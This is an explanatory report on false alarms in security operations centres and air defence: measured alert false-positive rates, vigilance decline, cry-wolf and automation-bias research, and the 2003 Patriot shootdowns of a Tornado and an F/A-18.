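Using a single base rate for all tracks can also mislead. A force that controls the air may face many enemy missiles and almost no enemy aircraft. The wartime threshold would then be reasonable for a track that is clearly a missile but far too low for an aircraft. If the criteria for recognising a missile are broad, as some of Patriot's were in 2003, a friendly aircraft can be misclassified as a missile. Reliable IFF adds evidence, so a crew can spare more friendly aircraft without letting more attackers through.

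### What analysts mean by a false positive

The highest figure in common use, 99%, is one lead analyst's estimate, reported by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) in *99% False Positives*. They surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs in Britain, Bulgaria and India. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and 2 disagreed. Estimates varied. One survey participant said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

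The interviews also showed that analysts use "false positive" for different things. Sometimes the detector is wrong and nothing relevant has happened. More often, according to the interviewees, the detector has correctly found what its rule describes, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. Alahmadi and colleagues call this a benign trigger. An example is an alert about an outdated version of Java that the computer's owner knows about and needs for old software.

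The distinction may explain why the 18 SOC staff whom Kokulu and colleagues had interviewed earlier did not regard false positives as a major problem. Staff who use the term only for detector errors could say this while still receiving many alerts that need no action.

Some cases are hard to place in either group. One SOC manager described a customer that sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale triggered an alert. The rule had matched the right words, but in a furniture order rather than an attack.

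### One set of alerts, several rates

In 2024 Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, published the most detailed count of this kind. They studied 115.6 million alerts from the network monitoring tool of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, collected between 2018 and 2022. For the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards, they also worked out the causes:

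- successful attacks, which broke into a system or did damage: 0.01%;
- failed attempts at an attack: 27%;
- benign triggers: 49%;
- unknown: 24%.

The 0.01% figure that Ndichu and colleagues cite comes from this SOC. The share of its alerts that are false depends on what counts as false.

| What counts as a false alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Anything except a known successful attack | 99.99% |
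| Harmless activity, whether or not the rule matched correctly | 49% to 73% |
| Detector errors only | At most 24% |

The ranges arise because the unknown alerts could be harmless, failed attacks, or attacks that the security operations centre missed. Published false-alarm rates can therefore range from under 50% to more than 99% even when the detectors are equally good.

Failed attempts account for much of the gap. Axelsson assumed at most two attempted intrusions a day, whereas the Illinois centre received about 6,800 alerts a day from attempts that it blocked automatically. Most of these alerts came from outsiders scanning the network for weak points. Only 11 attacks succeeded in the four years of data. An analyst who wants to know whether an intruder is inside the network can treat the blocked scans as noise, even though each one is a real attempt.

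Duplicate alerts also change the rate. In November 2021 an intruder took over one of the centre's servers through a badly configured database and used it to attack other machines. This set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of the same kind. The study links only 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards to successful attacks, so nearly all of those probably came from this one break-in. That category would be almost empty if it counted break-ins instead of alerts.

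How alerts are grouped can change the total even more. When one outsider scans many machines, the monitoring tool records a single alert. Yang and colleagues used connection records to list each scanned machine separately, which raised the total from 14.4 million alerts to 49.5 million without any additional activity by the attackers. If the number of alerts linked to successful attacks stayed the same, their share of the total would fall by more than two thirds.

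### Field data from 2025 and 2026

Teuwen and Zambon's study covers two customers of a commercial SOC, a large educational institution and a medium-sized IT company. Over 390 days from June 2022, detection rules produced about 30 million alerts and the SOC reported 42 incidents, or about one for every 700,000 alerts. The SOC counts an incident only when at least one step of an attack has succeeded. The alert total includes alerts from rules the SOC had switched off for being too noisy, so its analysts saw fewer than 30 million.

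The false alerts came mostly from a few rules. Only 791 of the roughly 281,000 rules meant to prompt an investigation produced any alerts, and about 80% of those produced less than one a day. One noisy rule raised an alert at every web request from programs that use a common software library, because some malicious programs use it too. Another rule, last updated in 2014, helped detect real incidents with very little noise. It raised an alert only after several suspicious requests, and at most once every two minutes.

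Uetz and colleagues found a similar concentration at another company, where six rules in a single tool produced 15,060 alerts in one week, some of them from a simulated attack. They also collected practitioners' reports on risk-based alerting, a method that combines signals about the same user or machine before a person reviews them. One organisation reported that false positives fell from 78% to 48%. These reports are anecdotal, and since the method can combine several alerts into one case, the two percentages may not measure the same thing.

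Rates like these also depend on people judging correctly which alerts were real. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working SOC alerts from their own organisation. The employees made the correct decision in 83% of cases.

When few alerts are real, that error rate can badly distort a measurement. Suppose analysts with 83% accuracy on both true and false alerts labelled the 1,019 alerts in the worked example. They would recognise about 16 of the 19 true alerts and wrongly mark 170 of the 1,000 false ones as attacks. Precision calculated from their labels would be 18%, when it was really 2%. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true ones. Rechecking the alerts marked as attacks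 would be a good start, because most of the mistakes in this example are there.

### The figures that vendors quote

Security companies often cite surveys that ask staff about their alerts. Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* (2025) describes one in which teams reported receiving an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignoring 67% of them. Teams cannot know whether an alert they never opened was false, so the 67% is not a false-positive rate. Wu and colleagues repeat figures of more than 17,000 alerts a week at a typical large company, over 51% of them false, and note that some studies put the false share at 60 to 80%.

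These percentages are lower than those from the Illinois centre and the commercial SOC if only successful attacks count as true. They are closer to the 49% to 73% of Illinois alerts that concerned harmless activity. The surveys may use a definition of false alarms closer to "alerts about harmless activity", or staff may be thinking of the alerts that reach them after software has removed the most obvious noise.

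Security Magazine reports that, in a 2022 cloud security survey, organisations with ten or more cloud security tools were 67% more likely to receive over 1,000 alerts a day than those with five or fewer. Some of the extra alerts may be duplicates, because several tools can report the same event, but larger organisations probably also have more tools and more activity to monitor. Stamus Networks, which sells network detection software, says that a 2025 SANS survey shows false positives getting worse.

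No one can judge Rapid7's claim of 99.93% accuracy on benign alerts without knowing the base rate. At the Illinois centre, software that closed every alert as harmless would have missed every successful attack and still been right 99.99% of the time, counting only successful attacks as harmful.

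## What repeated false alarms do to attention

Few analysts would choose to close every alert unread, but months of false alarms can push them towards it. The term "alert fatigue" covers at least four effects with different causes:

- vigilance decline: people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch;
- the rare-target effect: people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare;
- the cry-wolf effect: people respond more slowly, or less often, to an alarm that is often wrong;
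- burnout: staff become exhausted and resigned, and many leave.

Vigilance decline and the rare-target effect appear even in experiments without an alarm system, so removing false alarms would not always keep a crew vigilant.

### Keeping watch for hours

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay with radars that showed German submarines as small blips. The observers were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

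Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task, called the clock test. A pointer moved round a dial in regular steps, and volunteers had to report the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies. Later experiments found the same decline in many other tasks. Typically, at least half of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes and all of it within 20 to 35 minutes, so it would set in early in the long hours of boredom that General Vane described.

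Psychologists still disagree about what declines during a long watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people raise their threshold and so report fewer doubtful signals. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found instead that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from noise, fell. The speed of the task may explain the difference, since Mackworth and Taylor's participants responded every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less.

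A simpler possibility is that people stop looking. Suppose an observer catches 90% of signals and raises false alarms on 5% of other events while looking at the screen, but looks away for a third of the time. The overall rates fall to 60% and 3.3%. The standard formulas would then show sensitivity dropping from 2.9 to 2.1 and the threshold rising, although neither changed while the observer was looking. A commander can try to correct a high threshold with new instructions or incentives, but someone whose attention wanders probably needs a break.

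Real operations differ from the clock test in ways that can make performance worse or better. A faster stream of harmless events makes people slower and less accurate, even when the proportion of signals stays the same, which is a problem for anyone watching crowded airspace. But some experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals found little or no decline in detection over several hours, although people missed signals throughout.

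### Searching for something rare

A radar blip may vanish before anyone notices it, but a queued alert stays until somebody deals with it. Jeremy Wolfe, in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, draws the same contrast between vigilance experiments, where signals are brief, and medical screening, where the image remains until the reader moves on. One might expect people to miss little with unlimited time to look.

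Wolfe and his colleagues tested how the frequency of targets affects detection in a simulated baggage search. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes later studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, so experience does not remove it.

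People who rarely find a target miss more of them, partly because they need stronger evidence before reporting one, which also means they raise fewer false alarms. They also decide sooner that nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking studies showing that they look at fewer objects in each image. The equivalent in a SOC would be an analyst who closes an alert after reading only the severity score and the name of the rule.

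The lowest rate Wolfe tested was one target in 100 images. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rates in cancer screening and baggage checks well below that. Extending the curve to the Illinois centre's one true alert in 10,000 would be unwise, particularly because the curve comes from pictures and the alerts are text, but there is little reason to expect people to do better as targets become rarer.

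### Alarms that are often wrong

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz made "cry wolf" a scientific term in a 1984 book. In his experiments, he warned volunteers of an electric shock, cancelled it, and then warned them again. Their physical signs of fear were weaker at the second warning. The experiments did not show whether people would also stop acting on alarms.

In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues gave students a demanding task, interrupted it with alarms of varying reliability, and counted the responses. Most students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so when about half the alarms were true, they responded to about half of all the alarms.

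Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell which alarms are true. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them makes the right choice 75% of the time. A person who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) and ignores a quarter of the true ones. When precision is low, matching misses nearly all the true alerts. In the worked example of 19 true alerts among 1,019, an analyst who matched would answer 19 alerts a day and reach a true one about every three days. Real analysts can examine the evidence, so they should do better than chance, but only on the alerts they open.

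Some loss of response is justified, however. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing while it is silent. An operator's compliance should depend on how often the alarm is right, and reliance on how often silence means safety. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance without affecting reliance.

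Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the 30-second trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. One group had no help, and the other three had an aid that said "one" when it detected a failure. The experimenters told these three groups beforehand whether the aid would make mistakes and of which kind. The table covers 80 trials with 40 real failures.

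| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Failures without an alarm | Average response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s (same failures, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s |

Students whose aid was prone to false alarms responded more slowly than students with no aid, even though the aid signalled every failure. They eventually agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge before responding. They were also worse than the unaided group at telling failures from normal readings, and they accepted about a third of the false alarms.

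Reliance also fell. This aid never missed a fault, so the students could have given the joystick their full attention whenever it was silent. But they steered worse than students with a perfect aid, even before any alarm had sounded in a trial. Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations: the frequent interruptions may have been disruptive in themselves, obvious errors may have lowered trust in the whole system, or the students may have checked the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, reports an earlier drone simulation in which eye tracking also showed that false alarms drew people's eyes towards the raw data and away from their other work.

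The miss-prone aid reduced only reliance. Its users watched the gauge closely and rarely missed a problem that the aid failed to flag, but they still responded to its alarms at once. Each group had only eight people, and the delay was less than a second because the gauge took about a second to read. If checking an alarm means calling another unit, distrust could use up most of a crew's decision time.

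Other experiments complicate this result. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found that more false alerts made pilots less compliant but improved their performance on a second task. In a 2026 driving experiment, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings. Most experiments, however, find that people use alarm systems less than the systems' accuracy would justify, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. This is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

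### Why air traffic controllers did not ignore their alerts

The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from American air traffic controllers doing their normal work. They receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar data around 495 of these alerts and found that 45% were false, with rates from 28% to 58% at different centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these controllers left more true alerts unanswered or responded later.

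The controllers' alerts were about as accurate as the alarms in Dixon's experiment. About 55% of the alerts were true, compared with 40 of the 72 alarms (56%) from the aid that was prone to false alarms. Something other than accuracy must explain why the students slowed down and the controllers apparently did not.

The most likely explanation is that controllers usually knew about the problem already. Watching the traffic is their main job, and many had told a pilot to change course before the alert appeared. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found the same pattern in 607 conflict alerts at 22 facilities. When controllers acted, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. They took no action on 62% of alerts between airports and 44% of those near airports, and none of these cases led to an operational error.

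For a controller, the alert mostly confirms or corrects an existing judgement. Wickens and colleagues found that when two flight paths were hard to picture, controllers relied more on the absence of an alert and complied less with the alerts they received, which suggests that a person's own view of the situation matters. Patriot operators see the sky only through their equipment, and first-line security analysts often learn of an event from the alert itself, so both probably resemble the students more than the controllers.

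The study compared only a few centres, none with more than 58% false alerts, so it cannot show what happens at 95% or 99%. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months were false, and warns that controllers may come to disregard such alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues gave a similar warning about American controllers. They estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were of no use to controllers, which is higher than the 45% because it includes alerts that were correct but unnecessary.

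### What studies of security teams measure

Most evidence about alert fatigue in SOCs comes from asking staff. Analysts in Alahmadi and colleagues' study described declining judgement under a constant flow of false positives. Analysts know their work well, but they can't reliably judge how many attacks they have missed.

Burnout research has no founding experiment and depends even more on what staff say and how they behave at work. The term became established after the psychologist Herbert Freudenberger described exhausted volunteers at free clinics in 1974, and researchers now usually measure burnout by questionnaire. For *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), Sundaramurthy and colleagues spent six months doing fieldwork in a company's SOC and traced burnout to vicious circles of human, technical and managerial problems. For example, an analyst with little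 freedom to act learns little, so managers see no reason to grant more freedom. Fewer false alarms would make this job less tedious but might not make it less frustrating.

Experiments that measure performance are rarer. *Cry Wolf* (2020) introduced a simulation of an analyst's workstation, with real alarms from a university network, because its developers had found few such experiments. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (Layman and Roden, 2023), one group judged a set of alarms that was 50% false, and another judged a set that was 86% false. The second group took 40% longer and had 47% lower precision, but the groups did not differ significantly in the share of true attacks they recognised.

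The drop in precision is less worrying than it looks, because precision falls when a larger share of alarms are false, even if people judge them equally well. If both groups had correctly recognised 80% of true alarms and wrongly accepted 20% of false ones, precision would have been 80% in the first group and 39% in the second. The extra time is harder to dismiss because it could reflect distrust, although it could also mean that ruling out a false alarm takes longer than confirming a true one.

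*SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a way to test a whole SOC by planting artificial attacks among its normal alerts. In its trial, 124 students worked as analysts in two groups, one of which used a version of the alert software that raised more irrelevant alerts. The method detected differences in performance between the groups. It is useful mainly because the researchers know which alerts belong to an attack, so they can count the ones analysts miss.

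Recent studies of analysts often do not measure fatigue. Moosmann and colleagues did not examine how participants' accuracy changed with the number of false alarms or hours worked. Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation used fixed rules in place of analysts, such as escalating an alert when the detector's confidence is at least 70%, though they also propose a study with people. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of alert-screening software and found that only a few tested it in working security operations centres. Their review includes a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, which they class as vendor evidence.

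To measure fatigue itself, a SOC could plant the same kinds of attack at the beginning and end of a shift and compare how many its analysts catch each time. The difference would measure the loss of decision quality in Ndichu and colleagues' definition of fatigue.

### Breaks, planted targets and training

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for vigilance decline. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline. Telling people how well they were doing also worked, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate review another early experiment, in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the loss of detection and the slowing of reactions.

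Much of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, so rotating operators every half hour would be rather late, and brief interruptions in between might help more. Rotating operators between tasks probably works the same way interruptions do, though the evidence is less direct. Rotation also carries a risk in air defence, because a new operator needs time to understand what is on the screen, and a missile may arrive during the handover.

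Planted targets are meant to counter the rare-target effect by making targets less rare. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced delays before answering. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection improved only when they inserted short bursts of frequent targets and told people whether their answers were right. This remedy also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

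A SOC would need many planted alerts to change what its analysts expect. If one alert in 10,000 is true, it would take about 100 planted ones to raise the apparent rate of true alerts to 1%, and Wolfe's volunteers still missed 30% of targets at that rate. Raising it to 10% would take about 1,100 and add 11% to the work. A SOC would need far fewer if it concentrated them in a short burst, as Wolfe did. Mixing 50 planted alerts with 50 ordinary ones at the start of a shift would briefly raise the apparent rate to 50%, though nobody has shown that the benefit would last until the evening.

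The increase in false alarms matters more in air defence, where a crew that is more inclined to suspect an attack may also be more inclined to fire on a friendly aircraft. Commanders should therefore not judge such training only by how many targets a crew detects.

Incentives also affect detection. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned a larger reward than others, although rarity still affected performance more than reward did. In the 2025 experiments on motivation, giving participants false feedback about their results reduced misses, but a security manager could hardly mislead staff about their performance for long.

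Training helps most when people practise on the right material. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that volunteers who begin with frequent signals continue to do better when signals become rare. In one experiment it describes, several hundred practice trials made detection almost automatic, and performance then stayed level throughout the watch. This is promising for detecting missiles with familiar flight paths, but less so for detecting intruders who try to look like ordinary users.

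Explaining false alarms to people does not seem to prevent their effects. The students in Dixon's study knew beforehand that their aid would raise false alarms and never miss a failure. They still checked the gauge when the aid was silent, and took about four times as long to respond to its correct alarms as users of the perfect aid did.

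## How crews come to accept the machine's verdict

The students in Dixon's experiment kept checking an aid because it had so often raised false alarms. When an aid is nearly always right, people tend to check it less and to be unprepared when it is wrong. In 2003, Patriot crews believed their aid was that reliable.

Psychologists call the drop in checking complacency. When a decision is due, it can lead to automation bias, in which people accept the machine's output uncritically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two resulting mistakes, errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. The reverse tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

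A person can usually follow a machine without being biased. Suppose a person correctly identifies 70% of aircraft as friendly or hostile, a program correctly identifies 90%, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases they will disagree about 34 times, and the program will be right in 27 of those. A person who always defers to the program will therefore be right 90 times instead of 70, but will abandon a correct answer in 7 cases. Deferring becomes bias when the person has evidence that would identify some of those 7 cases and either does not check it or dismisses it.

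### Aids that are usually right

In one of the standard experiments, published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simple simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer that announced important readings and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the computer might not be. When the computer failed to announce an event, its users responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. When the computer's advice contradicted the gauges, its users followed the advice about 65% of the time.

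Professionals make these errors too. In a 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues showed airline pilots in a simulator a false message about an engine fire, with none of the other signs of a fire. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. Most of them later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared, so a crew's recollections can be unreliable evidence when reconstructing an accident.

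People become more complacent when a system performs steadily. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave volunteers two manual tasks while an automated system monitored simulated engines. The volunteers had to step in when the system failed. They caught 82% of the failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a later review of several studies, which also found that people made more errors of automation bias with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

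Making a machine more reliable can therefore increase the number of its mistakes that operators miss. If a system made 200 errors and its operators caught 82% of them, they would miss 36. If an improved version made only 100 errors but the operators caught just 33%, they would miss 67. Few real improvements would change people's checking that sharply, but a crew's performance with an old version of the software is still a poor guide to its performance with a new one.

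### Soldiers and AI advice

Most experiments on automation bias have used small American samples and non-military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Using both kinds of adviser helps separate trust in machines from a general willingness to take advice.

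Participants with the least experience and knowledge of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also made a difference.

The researchers assigned each participant an adviser but could not assign prior knowledge of AI, so the curve may partly reflect other differences between the groups. If knowledge itself is the cause, a short introductory course could do harm by moving soldiers from suspicion to overconfidence and leaving them there.

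A later study by Kahn and colleagues casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's view that the public is a fair substitute for the military in this task. Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect people who identify aircraft for a living to behave differently. In May 2025, the later study gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning that it was closer to the level that was warranted.

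The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test about two years after the public did, when AI tools had become far more familiar. They were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey in which a wrong answer put nobody in danger.

"Black Box Warfare" describes two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). The experiments used a close copy of a real AI system for choosing targets to examine how it affected combat decisions. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, particularly when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Participants showed less aversion when the system explained its recommendations. This is an improvement only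 if the explanations make people accept correct recommendations more readily than wrong ones, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation could also reduce aversion.

These findings do not rule out automation bias in air defence crews. Participants in the aircraft test formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, but a Patriot operator usually starts from the software's label. A crew that sees a missile coming towards it may also fear that it will die if it waits, whereas an officer choosing a target on the ground may fear harming civilians.

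### The Tornado

By 2003 the Army had given its Patriot crews many reasons to accept what the screen showed. Early guidance was to leave automatic mode off, but a 2002 manual made it the default, according to Kahn and colleagues. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that this information never reached operator training. He summarises the prevailing culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

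Early on 23 March 2003, local time, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The main public account of what followed is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

Ground staff had checked the aircraft's IFF before the engines started, and the crew later confirmed that the switches were in the right positions. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported nothing wrong. But the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF challenge during the mission. It also concluded that the IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

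The Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles aimed at ground troops. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. It could send encrypted Mode 4 challenges but did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the poor communications might have made those codes harder to obtain. It found that the missing codes made the accident more likely, but could not say that Mode 1 would have saved the aircraft.

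As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their system sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

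The missing reply was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier exercises. The panel put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1. If we assume that 5% of friendly flights failed to reply, there would have been 200 silent friendly flights for every missile. The rest of the evidence had to come from the flight path, and the criteria were too broad for it to provide enough.

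Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. The RAF board says the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The difference affects any judgement of the crew, because a minute might have been long enough to ask the battalion through the neighbouring battery, but 10 seconds would not have been.

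### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April a Patriot radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher became ready.

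The interceptors were PAC-3s, a newer type that carries its own radar seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. With no missile at the expected position, the seeker locked on to a nearby U.S. Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed while returning to his aircraft carrier. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain at the time that they had hit an aircraft.

Other accounts describe the error differently. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the military inquiry found that two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures. The published summary did not explain how. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the MIT physicist Theodore Postol suggested that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals, creating false targets that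 the system then matched with real aircraft. This could reconcile the two versions. He also thought the interceptors' homing was faulty, because they had changed course sharply to reach the jets. Raytheon, the manufacturer, pointed instead to identification and awareness problems that went beyond Patriot.

### Decision leverage points

Hawley uses the term "decision leverage points" for the places in an automated engagement where an operator can influence what the system will do. The standby order was an attempt to add one to Patriot's automatic mode. The logic of an automatic launch against a ballistic missile, much simplified, was:

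launch = M and A and R

In automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the battery fires when the software has labelled a track a ballistic missile and a launcher is ready. Standby had kept the launchers from being ready. When the false track appeared, the battery was in automatic mode and the software had labelled the track a ballistic missile, so the director's order to ready the launchers met the last condition for firing. In semi-automatic mode, an operator would also have had to press "engage", and the same order would have been the harmless preparation he intended.

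Hawley says the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The hold had worked until then, because the launchers fired nothing while on standby. But a hold is a useful check only if the person who releases it knows what the release will do. Here the same order could mean "prepare" or "fire", depending on a setting at another level of command.

A hold on a particular target would be safer. If the director had needed to release a specific track, with a warning that the battery would fire at once, he would have known that he was ordering an engagement. Lifting a launcher hold would not have made this clear, because it permits every automatic shot from that launcher.

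After launch, operators could still destroy the missiles in flight, but the director would have had to realise within seconds that his order had started an engagement and that the target was false.

### Two engagements out of eleven

American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements during the main combat phase of the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, for a friendly-fire rate of 18%. In a separate incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but no one was injured.

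The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements clearly succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. A crew that believed the system's missile warnings would have been right most of the time.

Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in 20,500. With about 60 batteries deployed, the panel estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could be expected to happen eventually. The low base rate of real attacks had the same effect here as it does on network alerts.

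The panel concluded that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but that these conditions called for more operator control.

### Cause and blame

The inquiries agreed on many of the facts but placed the main fault at different points.

| Inquiry | Causes it emphasised | Where it placed responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| RAF board, on the Tornado | Broad missile criteria, rules of engagement, training, isolation of the battery, IFF, flight routes | Many organisations, including British ones; the crew had followed the rules |
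| U.S. Central Command, on the Tornado | Failure of the aircraft's IFF | No negligence by the crew |
| U.S. Army board, on both | Rote training and crews with too little expertise | Training, but also the tactical director in the F/A-18 case |
| Defense Science Board | IFF, poor sharing of information, automatic operation | Design and practice across the air defence system |
| Hawley | Automation introduced without regard for its effect on operators | Decisions by designers, trainers and commanders over many years |

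*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports Central Command's conclusions. The IFF failure, which Central Command emphasised, helps explain why this Tornado was shot down when thousands of other flights were not. But that failure should not be fatal by itself, and the RAF board's longer list of factors explains why nothing else stopped the engagement.

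The Army board's reports are classified, but Hawley quotes some of their language. The board concluded that the Army should not entrust such a deadly system to crews with so little training. It also recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, because it believed he had enough evidence after launch to stop the engagement. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was. He argues that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

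The board's two findings are hard to reconcile, because an officer can hardly be faulted for failing to recognise a false track in seconds if the Army had not taught crews how to do so. The stronger criticism is that he gave an order without knowing its effect, although whoever designed the standby procedure shares responsibility for that. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished. A press report preserved in the AI Incident Database quotes him saying he did not hold the young soldiers personally responsible.

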